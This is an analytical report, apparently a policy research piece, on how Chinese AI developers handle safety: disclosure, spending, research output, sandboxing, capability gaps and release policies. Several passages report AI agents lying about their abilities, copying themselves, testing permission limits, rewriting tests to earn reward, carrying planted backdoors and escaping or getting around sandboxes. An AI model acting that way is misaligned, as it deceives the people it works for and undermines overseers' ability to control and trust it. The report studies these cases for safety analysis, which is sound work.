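Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers commonly treat safety as mainly a matter of complying with the law. Such a company has another reason not to publish its test results, because its main audience is the regulator. Once the regulator has accepted the paperwork, publishing the same results brings questions from journalists and competitors but no further permission to operate. Disclosure can also be outside a company's control, as the removal of Z.ai's public list of software flaws suggests.

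The shortage of computing power could explain why a company runs fewer safety tests, but it is a poor reason not to publish the results, because publishing them takes almost no computing power.

Developers have safety reasons to keep some test details secret. A detailed report on how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could help the next attacker, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and make the test worthless. These are reasons to withhold the questions and the dangerous answers. DeepSeek could still have announced in 2025 which model it had tested, in which areas and on what date, and whether the results had delayed a release, without helping an attacker.

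## Evidence on research priorities and spending

Safety tests take staff and computing time that could go into a company's next model, so how a company divides these resources would be better evidence of its priorities than its statements about safety. No leading Chinese developer appears to publish its safety spending, but the available evidence suggests that most put cheaper models, AI agents, domestic chips and revenue first. ByteDance made the most specific new commitment to safety research in 2026.

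### How far to trust each kind of source

Audited accounts are the most reliable evidence of spending, because an outside auditor checks them and directors can face penalties for false statements. Press reports from unnamed sources are the least reliable, although they are sometimes the only evidence of a private deal. The table lists sources from most to least reliable.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
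|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and stock-market filings | Total research spending, computing costs, staff numbers | Private companies need not publish them, and safety need not be a separate item |
| Technical papers | What researchers built and found | The company chooses what to publish and rarely gives the cost |
| Job advertisements and announcements of new teams | Which skills a company wants and who is in charge | They describe plans, and some are partly publicity |
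| Leaders' remarks | What a company wants and what it lacks | The speaker often has something to sell or to ask for |
| Press reports | Private deals and internal decisions | Outsiders often cannot check them |

A reliable source may still be uninformative about safety. A company's accounts can give its research spending to the nearest thousand yuan without mentioning safety, while a less reliable source, such as a leaked email, may describe a new safety team in detail.

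### The listings of Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax had to disclose much more to investors when they went public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* highlights these disclosures as a new source on how major Chinese developers describe AI safety.

Such descriptions deserve more weight than a blog post because a company that hides a known risk from investors may face legal action. But a listing document covers risks to the business, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If someone used a downloaded model to help make a pathogen, the company's share price might fall only if the harm was traced back to it.

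The documents are less useful for working out safety spending. International accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not how much of it went on safety. Some companies voluntarily break the total down into categories such as salaries and rented computing power, but this doesn't show what the purchases were used for, since the same rented chips can both train a model and test it for dangers.

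A company's plans for the money it raises have the same limitation. If it promises to spend most of the proceeds on developing models, it could keep that promise with a large safety team or with none.

Private companies such as DeepSeek do not have to publish even their total spending. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts, but these cover each company's whole group, including shopping, games and cloud services.

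### The scale of investment

In 2025, the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while comparable Chinese companies invested less than $40 billion combined. Cheung and Wang take these figures from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

Chinese spending probably rose in 2026. According to press reports in May, ByteDance was considering capital spending of about $70 billion for the year, well above the Chinese companies' combined AI investment in 2025. ByteDance had not committed to that amount, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because capital spending can include things other than AI.

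The state may add a lot more. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of Chinese technology news from ETO, a Georgetown University project, includes a report that Beijing plans to invest 2 trillion yuan (somewhat under $300 billion) in national computing infrastructure, and that 80 per cent of the equipment would have to be Chinese. Spread over five years, for example, the investment would add less than $60 billion a year.

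These totals matter for safety even without a breakdown. If companies in both countries spent 1 per cent of their AI investment on safety, the American companies would have at least $3.5 billion and the Chinese companies less than $400 million, based on the 2025 figures. Both would be giving safety the same priority, but the Chinese companies could pay for far fewer researchers and chips. Some costs also would not fall with the budget, because a serious test of biological risks needs much the same experts however much money the developer has.

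### DeepSeek's new investors

DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, in June 2026, according to ETO. Major institutional investors, including the Chinese government, supplied 30 billion yuan of it. A month earlier, the Chinese press had reported that the state's semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a "$45 billion financing round". That figure was most likely the value of the whole company rather than the amount being raised.

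Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. They attribute its valuation to its fame as a national champion and an expectation of state support. This could make safety work easier to afford, because the company is under less pressure to earn money from each model. But investors who backed a national champion may be impatient to see it catch up with OpenAI.

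State ownership could also become a form of oversight, since a large shareholder can question the company about a dangerous model. But DeepSeek's new investors cannot outvote its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who kept full voting control. Other start-ups have resisted selling shares to the state because, as Graylin found, companies planning to expand abroad see state ownership as a liability there.

Liang has been clearest about his need for chips. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, he said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000 (8 per cent), according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, so DeepSeek alone would have needed more than a quarter of them.

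Liang's remarks are fairly credible, even though company leaders often exaggerate to investors, because they could discourage the people whose money is supposed to help him catch up. He called the chip shortage "basically unsolvable" for now and expected it to last at least three years. With so few chips, safety testing competes with training for computing time, but Liang's remarks do not show how DeepSeek divides that time between them.

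### Where the effort goes

The shortage helps explain why Chinese developers work so hard on efficiency. ETO cites a Chinese press report that DeepSeek's V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks at a cost hundreds of times lower and ran on Chinese chips. The comparison probably favors V4 because it covers only some tasks, but low cost is clearly one of DeepSeek's main aims.

Developers also spend a lot of engineering time on domestic chips. Several told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that engineers had to adapt their models to run well on them. Chinese companies still trained frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Supporting both kinds of hardware takes up staff who could otherwise work on the models themselves, including their safety.

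Revenue also strongly influences developers' decisions. Graylin reports that Chinese customers pay for AI video but very little for chatbots and other text services, so developers increasingly depend on customers abroad. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about income from the API. Neither side is reported to have argued mainly about safety.

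A columnist in The Korea Times writes that the Chinese industry has been putting significantly more resources into AI agents, though she gives no amounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai all published technical papers on training agents in 2026, which supports her claim.

Chinese AI developers describe different goals. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that the company is aiming for superintelligence and AI that improves itself, according to Colville. Graylin heard a more modest aim from Chinese developers in general, AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Tang's goal makes research on loss of control much more urgent for Z.ai, because a system that improves itself could develop abilities that its makers' tests weren't designed to measure.

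### ByteDance's two safety departments

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin, its video business, and Seed, its AI research unit. TechNode reports that the department grew out of a global data team from 2023 and that, despite its name, its work consists of finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and checking quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

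The department's reported tasks are ordinary preparation of training data, which every developer needs to do. This work can make a model safer, for example if the team removes instructions for making weapons, but counting all the department's staff as safety researchers would make ByteDance look far more concerned about severe risks than the evidence justifies.

Translation adds to the problem. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that the Chinese term for AI safety also covers AI security, which means protecting systems and data from attack. A Chinese "safety" team may therefore work mainly on preventing data leaks.

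ByteDance's Seed AI lab set up a team for model safety and alignment in October. The state-backed newspaper The Paper first reported the news from an internal email, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Seed soon confirmed the plan in a public recruitment post. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes the team's purpose as making models follow human intentions and safety constraints, with more investment in the safety of agents.

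Seed said in its post that it wanted to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The researchers would work on safety training, automated searches for weaknesses, tools for monitoring and explaining a model's behaviour, and preparations for new risks. Seed also said it would seek independent testing.

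Seed's most valuable promise was computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams receive. Ten researchers would have an extraordinary amount if Seed meant the same total, but only a small share if it meant the same amount per person, because the teams that build frontier models are usually much larger. Outsiders cannot check whether Seed keeps this promise in either sense, but they will be able to see whether it publishes an independent test.

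The Paper called ByteDance's Seed the first Chinese frontier lab with a standalone safety and alignment department. ByteDance had already done such research, and Concordia AI's 2024 report lists the company's Responsible AI team among China's main safety research groups. The US-based Center for AI Safety included one of the team's papers, on unlearning (making a model lose selected knowledge), in a list of the best safety papers of 2023. However, Concordia AI left ByteDance off a chart of the groups' locations in China because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work.

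### What the paper counts show

Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its May 2024 report, up from six a month in the previous seven months, for a total of roughly 130. It included only papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, and only those on large models or AI for scientific research.

The rise is evidence of growing interest, but some of it may reflect a change in which models researchers study. Concordia AI left out safety papers about smaller models, so a professor who moved the same work from small models to large ones would have entered the count without doing more safety research.

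Most of the work came from universities. Concordia AI identified the main groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the research. It listed every group with a researcher who had held that position on at least three papers. The eleven groups that qualified included teams at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and two company teams, at ByteDance and Microsoft's Asian research laboratory. Shanghai AI Lab has since become especially productive, accounting for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database by October 2026, according to ChinaTalk.

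These figures do not give the companies' share, and joint papers would make any such share hard to interpret. In one joint paper, researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied backdoors in AI agents. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, and the agent behaves normally until it meets the trigger. The researchers had considerable success attacking agents that shop online or use software tools. Tencent's name on the paper shows that the company was interested in the problem, but not whether it paid for a large project or one employee's time.

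Alignment, which means making models act as people intend, was the most popular subject in 2024. Researchers did relatively little work on how large models function internally. By 2026, Concordia AI's newsletters included technical papers on models' internal workings, agent security, and AI for science, as *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* shows. Other recent papers dealt with deception by agents, weaknesses in how agents use tools, and automated red-teaming.

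Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, from university papers to technical reports, and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their permissions. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, in The Straits Times, describes a case in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities to win a simulated business contract, and kept lying when the researchers told them to try again. Many of the agents came from Chinese developers, but others only ran on a Chinese model. A study of a company's model is therefore weak evidence that the company itself invests in safety.

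### How DeepSeek contains its agents

The most informative company paper of 2026 for this question describes DSec, an infrastructure system for running agents in sandboxes during training and testing. DeepSeek submitted the paper in September, and Liang is one of its more than 130 authors.

Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns mainly by predicting text, an agent learns by doing tasks on a computer, such as writing programs, installing software and opening websites. Each action changes the computer and may break it, so every attempt needs a clean copy, called a sandbox. According to 克雷西 (2026) in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名*, DSec can create more than 5,000 sandboxes a second and run 380,000 at once. A single cluster has about 160 machines with 30,000 processor cores.

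DeepSeek uses four kinds of sandbox and matches them to the task.

| Task | Sandbox | Separation from the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a short programming puzzle | A single function that runs and returns an answer | Weakest |
| Repairing a real program | A container, which has its own files but shares the machine's operating system | Moderate |
| Security exercises or controlling a browser | A small virtual machine with its own operating system | Strong |
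| Using commercial desktop software | A complete virtual computer running Windows or macOS | Strongest |

Stronger isolation uses more computing power, so giving every puzzle a full virtual machine would be wasteful. But an agent practising cyberattacks in just a container might damage the host machine and every other task running on it.

Separation does not stop reward hacking, because an agent can cheat without leaving its sandbox. Suppose DeepSeek asks an agent to repair a program and rewards it when the program passes a test. The agent could rewrite the test so that anything passes. It would still get the reward, and training would make it more likely to cheat again. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's agents were learning to exploit loopholes in this way.

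DeepSeek's researchers conclude that no single mechanism can prevent every kind of misbehaviour or system failure. According to 刘, they warn that agents may destroy files, use up resources, disrupt other tasks or find answers by unintended routes. DSec therefore combines sandboxes with monitoring and limits on what agents can access, so engineers can spot new problems as they appear.

This is serious work on a real safety problem, but DeepSeek would have needed most of it anyway, because an agent that learns to cheat is a worse product and one that crashes a cluster wastes scarce computing power. Much of the paper is about efficiency. The researchers estimate that about 90 per cent of sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they request, and DSec reassigns the idle capacity. The safeguards also stay at DeepSeek, so someone who downloads the finished model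 gets whatever behaviour it learned in training but not the system that monitored it.

In its June paper, Alibaba's Qwen team looked for reliable ways to reward coding agents, though it considered some cheating inevitable. The paper complements DeepSeek's, because if every reward has loopholes, a company has to keep watching its agents. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to study cheating, which may be why their published work on it is much more detailed than their work on biological weapons.

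### Money for independent research

Independent groups could study the subjects that companies neglect, but an October 2026 ChinaTalk article found that independent safety work in China had "basically no money". The article estimates that donors in Western countries give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, but it gives no comparable total for China.

China has enough wealth to spend more on AI safety. Its charities received about $21 billion in 2023, and even the higher estimate of Western safety funding is less than 3 per cent of that. Most of the money goes to health (37 per cent) and education (25 per cent). China's 2016 charity law encourages donors to support causes that the government already recognises as useful, and AI safety is a new cause.

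Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Another law from 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the police oversee the system. Before the law, many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad. Within a few years, they were getting about the same share from Chinese donors.

Companies supplied 77 per cent of Chinese donations in 2023, compared with 7 per cent in the United States, where individuals give most of the money. Large technology companies are therefore among the most likely donors to AI safety in China. An independent group that accepted their money would risk the same conflict of interest as a tester who depends on contracts with developers.

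The state funds safety research, but mostly at institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also build models, and CAICT advises the industry ministry on much more than AI. Safety research has to compete with that work for funding. According to ChinaTalk, researchers at such institutions also have less freedom to spend years on an unpopular idea before officials consider it important.

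Some useful work is cheap. Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's model without even getting free computing time from the company, according to The Straits Times. But a small group can hardly afford to run laboratory trials with biologists or retrain a very large model to see what it can do without its safeguards.

### Why nobody can calculate a safety share

Even with full access to a company's accounts, an analyst would have to decide which spending counts as safety. A hypothetical company might spend 1 billion yuan a year on research, including 10 million on testing for severe risks, 40 million on training its models to refuse harmful requests, 100 million on filtering forbidden content and 150 million on sandboxes and monitoring for its agents.

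| What the analyst counts | Amount (million yuan) | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe risks only | 10 | 1% |
| Tests and refusal training | 50 | 5% |
| Those two and content filtering | 150 | 15% |
| All four | 300 | 30% |

All four answers are defensible. A Chinese regulator would probably include the filtering, while a researcher worried about biological weapons would leave it out. The sandboxes are the hardest to classify because DeepSeek's paper shows that they make agents both cheaper to train and easier to keep under control.

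Chinese AI developers' published figures do not show how much they spend on safety. Z.ai could report its total research spending accurately without listing safety separately, and ByteDance has announced ten safety jobs but no budget for them. American developers generally do not publish safety spending either, so outsiders cannot compare the share of research spending that goes to safety in the two countries.

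This also makes spending targets difficult to enforce. Chinese experts were already discussing minimum levels of funding for AI safety research in 2024, according to Concordia AI. A company could meet almost any minimum by relabelling work it already does, as the example of ByteDance's data department suggests. It would be harder to inflate the number of people who work full-time on severe risks, or the computing time used to test each flagship model before release. Neither figure would help attackers.

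## How the gap to the leading models affects engagement

Eric Xu of Huawei expects Chinese developers to worry more about severe risks once their own models are capable enough to show those risks. Checking this against what companies have done requires knowing how far they were behind the leading models at the time, and published estimates range from no gap to two years.

### How far behind

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. It estimated that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. An earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. These figures compare open models with closed ones, but the highest-scoring open models in the index are Chinese.

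Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, had scored higher, so Kimi was at least five months behind. But the margins of error are wide. Epoch's range for Kimi, about 148 to 159, includes its best estimate of 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released three days later.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures cyber skill separately. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models four months older, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well as one five months older. Both were further behind on a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task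 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did not get as far as a second-tier American model seven months older.

The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 depended even more on the test. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week after the launch, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most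 serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Lawfare reads the joint evaluation as putting Kimi K3 about six months behind.

Two other estimates cover capability more broadly. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind.

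| What is compared | Date | Position of the Chinese or open models |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, best open and best closed models | May 2026 | 4 months behind |
| The US government's combined measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 and 5 months behind |
| Long simulated cyberattack, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | July 2026 | Almost 7 months and more than 7 months behind |
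| Front-end coding, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Ahead of the leading American models |
| Many benchmarks, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Overall estimate for Chinese models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months behind |
| Judgement of Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai | January 2026 | The gap may not have narrowed |
| Computing power, according to Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek | May 2026 | 5 per cent of the American total, or two years behind |

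Percentages can make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent. These are differences in score, so their size depends on how hard the tests are. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build an online coffee shop. Most of them built one that worked perfectly, so the task could not show which model is better at anything harder. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the harder Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a difference of 28 per cent.

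Lags in months can mislead too. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had by then reached 60. The 3.4-month figure measures how long ago someone else reached Z.ai's level, not how long Z.ai will need to reach 60. UK AISI similarly cautions that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict when open models will make the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that two American models made in April 2026.

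Liang's two-year figure is about resources. Cheung and Wang report that he told investors China had 5 per cent of American computing power, which is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much. Chinese models are much less than two years behind on tests, so their makers evidently do a lot with few chips. Tang made his more pessimistic remark six months before Kimi K3, but later events partly support him. Tom's Hardware contrasts a September estimate that the gap was three to six months with a November estimate of up to nine months. It attributes the change partly to tighter American limits on renting chips in other Asian countries and to new defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

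### Why the gap could matter

A developer whose models trail the leading ones may think they add little danger. The Z.ai engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed made a similar argument. Officials in Beijing also seem to have been fairly relaxed about the risk. They allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, from which Tech Policy Press infers that they did not consider it unacceptable.

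The engineer was talking about threats to China's national security. His argument is much weaker for crime, because criminals cannot freely use the stronger American models, whose makers filter requests and ban accounts. UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off these safeguards to measure what American models could do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Such an attack does not need a data centre either. UK AISI put the cost of one long run at about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

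The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. But a Chinese-speaking hacker has already used agents running on DeepSeek and Kimi models, along with an older version of Claude, to attack as many as 100 organisations, according to a Forbes report cited by NDTV Profit. The use of Claude shows that closed services do not stop every criminal either. Still, the danger an open model adds depends on what people could otherwise get, which for many is a filtered service or an older open model.

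Scarce computing power could also leave developers with less of it for testing. Developers made this argument to Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai, and according to Lawfare, nearly every AI researcher its contributors met in China complained about a lack of chips. But running a test can be very cheap. Ten attempts at the network attack with V4 Pro would cost about $12 at the price above. Building the simulated network, hiring biologists or retraining a large model to remove its refusals costs far more, but only the retraining needs many advanced chips. The shortage is therefore a better excuse for skipping the most demanding tests than for publishing no test results.

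Companies that are catching up have a strong reason to hurry, because a model held back two months for safety tests may look dated on release if rivals have advanced in the meantime. NDTV Profit reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month even as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking the industry to slow down. But the leading American developers are racing too, and many customers choose Chinese models for their price. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that automates companies' routine work, cut its AI costs from $1 million to $100,000 a month by moving most of the work to MiniMax's M2.7. Its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem, so another month of testing at MiniMax would probably not have changed his choice.

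Being behind also lets a company learn from the leaders' safety work. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, American companies had been running models with similar cyber skills for four months. Z.ai could study how people misused those models and which safeguards worked. But many of the safeguards depend on controlling access, which a company gives up when it publishes the weights.

Developers behind the leaders may also copy abilities without copying the safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks, since a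 closed service that refuses to help with attacks provides few useful answers about them to copy. If that is the reason, Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks is a side effect of Anthropic's safeguards and not evidence of caution at Moonshot.

Finally, leading developers may leave others out of their safety arrangements. Anthropic chose which institutions could use its Mythos model first, and a Chinese developer outside that group could not learn from what those institutions found. But exclusion only partly explains why Chinese developers remain outside such arrangements. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies, and most did not sign. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, so Moonshot could read them before it published the model's weights four days later.

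### A threshold that moves with the frontier

DeepSeek's December policy formalizes the idea that a weaker model adds little danger. In each risk area, a model below the strongest open model is at L1, one that matches or beats the leading closed models is at L3, the strictest level, and one in between is at L2.

DeepSeek controls only its own model's score. Suppose that in January it finishes a model that completes 60 per cent of a set of difficult cyber tasks, and then leaves the model unchanged for a year. The table compares DeepSeek's rule with a fixed threshold of 55 per cent. All the figures are invented.

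| Month | DeepSeek's model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level under DeepSeek's rule | Fixed threshold of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 42 | 58 | L3 | Above |
| June | 60 | 52 | 74 | L2 | Above |
| December | 60 | 65 | 88 | L1 | Above |

In January, DeepSeek could publish the weights only after documenting a safety margin below its red lines. By December, it would need only an ordinary safety assessment, even though the model could attack as many systems as before.

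There is a reasonable argument for this outcome. By December anyone can download a model that scores 65, so DeepSeek would protect few people by withholding one that scores 60. Defenders have also had eleven months to fix the flaws such models tend to find. But another open model can still add danger if it is cheaper or runs on a smaller computer. Attack runs of the same length, for example, can cost $46 or $1.19 depending on the model.

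A competitor's release could easily relax DeepSeek's rules. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32. If DeepSeek's policy had applied in July 2026 and used that test, a model scoring 28 per cent would have moved from L2 to L1 when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

A fixed threshold avoids this problem. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that what a model can do is a more pressing question than which country leads. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and one that is too low will hold back harmless models for years. A company that loses customers as a result will be tempted to drop the threshold.

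DeepSeek could combine the two approaches by keeping its three levels but analysing every model that scores above a fixed threshold against its red lines, including models at L1. Its experts could still conclude that a release would add little danger, but only after examining the model.

### What companies did as the gap changed

If engagement rises as the gap closes, Chinese companies should have done the most on safety when their models were closest to the best American ones. The table lists model releases and estimates of the gap alongside the main safety steps from 2024 to 2026. Two entries rest on sources that give little more detail than this: CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, and Concordia AI wrote in an October 2026 headline that Kimi "curbs cyber offense".

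| Date | Releases and the gap | What companies did about safety |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | Z.ai signs the Seoul commitments |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Seventeen companies sign the AIIA commitments |
| January–February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | MiniMax and 01.ai sign the Seoul commitments |
| September–October 2025 | Open models three months behind overall, six to ten in cyber | DeepSeek reportedly tests for severe risks in private |
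| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No major step announced |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | The system card mentions no safety tests before release |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind overall | No outside test announced before release |
| June–July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3; open models four to seven months behind in cyber | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch |
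| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai releases the model in stages and works on a risk framework for open weights |
| October 2026 | – | ByteDance creates a safety and alignment team; Moonshot limits Kimi's attacking skills |
| November 2026 | Hy4, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro; gap of up to nine months | Tencent has outsiders test Hy4; Alibaba withholds weights; an outside assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears |
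| December 2026 | – | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

The timing does not fit the simple prediction that developers engage more as the gap narrows. Epoch's shortest estimate of the gap, three months, dates from October 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.2 two months later without publishing any safety tests. Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding ranking in July 2026, and Moonshot published the weights that same month. Most of the substantial steps toward engagement came between September and December, when the estimated gap was growing again.

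Companies may react late. A company needs months to hire safety researchers and design tests, so the steps of autumn 2026 could be a response to the strong models of that summer. This explanation is plausible for ByteDance's new team but less plausible for DeepSeek, whose R1 was a worldwide success in January 2025, almost eleven months before V3.2.

A better explanation may be that engagement depends on a model's own abilities, not its distance from the leader. GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps of the simulated network attack on average, and Kimi K3, which came out about a month later, completed 17. A Chinese model can fall further behind the best American one and still be more dangerous than its predecessor. Its developers will see that danger in their own tests, regardless of OpenAI's progress. This is close to Xu's original idea, which was about developers who "feel the risks" of powerful models.

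The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027 if the gap keeps growing. Companies that respond to how far they trail the leading models should lose interest in severe risks, while companies that respond to their own models' abilities should do more about those risks than they did in 2026.

### Other explanations

New regulation could explain why so many companies acted within a few months of each other, but only if they were preparing for stricter rules. The commerce ministry had called in several of them over the summer, TC260 warned about loss of control in September, and draft export rules followed in October. None of these measures required Tencent to bring in outside testers or ByteDance to recruit alignment researchers.

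The gap may also affect engagement through regulation. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that China's leaders use technology to promote growth when they feel vulnerable and tighten control when they feel strong. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, for example, they gave Chinese companies more regulatory flexibility to help them catch up. CNAS adds that openness and security become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. A closing gap could therefore lead officials to act first and companies to follow some months later, which would make it very hard to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of state action.

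Incidents are another possible explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which then used GLM-5.2 to investigate because more restricted American models were less helpful. CNA reports that, according to researchers who spoke to Reuters, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at UK AISI in August. The companies' later steps match these events quite well. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but none has announced a similar limit on biology. A company worried about its general closeness to the frontier would probably have addressed both.

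American pressure gave companies a commercial reason to look safe. El Financiero reports that the US government might ban Chinese models, which Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all use. A Chinese developer with customers like these could lose a lot from one serious accident. But Moonshot's conduct suggests this was not the main cause. Its Kimi K3 model prompted much of the alarm in Washington, which should have made it one of the most cautious developers, yet it published the weights of an even larger model in November.

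Stock listings explain less about which companies acted. Z.ai and MiniMax both had to describe their risks to investors when they went public, yet only Z.ai took major new steps in the autumn. DeepSeek and ByteDance also acted, though neither was listed. Private companies have investors to reassure too. NDTV Profit reports that Moonshot raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

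These pressures all grew during the same few months and affected mostly the same companies. With so few companies and dates to compare, timing alone cannot show which pressure mattered most.

### Companies at a similar distance

Comparing companies with one another removes some of this difficulty, because they all faced the same government and news. In April 2026, three of them had models within two points of each other on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. These differences are much smaller than the margins of error.

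By November the three companies were treating their flagship models differently. Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Alibaba had withheld those of Qwen4-Max, and Z.ai had promised to publish those of GLM-5.4, but only after a safety assessment. The companies' relative positions may have changed since April, but the prediction would still fail, because the company closest to the frontier was also the most willing to release its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

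DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind the leading models than GLM-5.2 was on both of UK AISI's cyber measures, and Concordia AI later found the August version below the best open models in every risk area. Yet DeepSeek went on to publish the most detailed release rules of any Chinese developer.

Business strategy may explain more of these differences than the gap to the leading models does. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Z.ai product director Li Zixuan said the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the company to publish its own models' weights and become famous first: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." He also thought Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API unless its models were open.

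On this account, a company that is behind gives away its model weights to attract users, and has less reason to do so once it has those users. It may therefore become more closed as it catches up, without becoming more worried about danger.

### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

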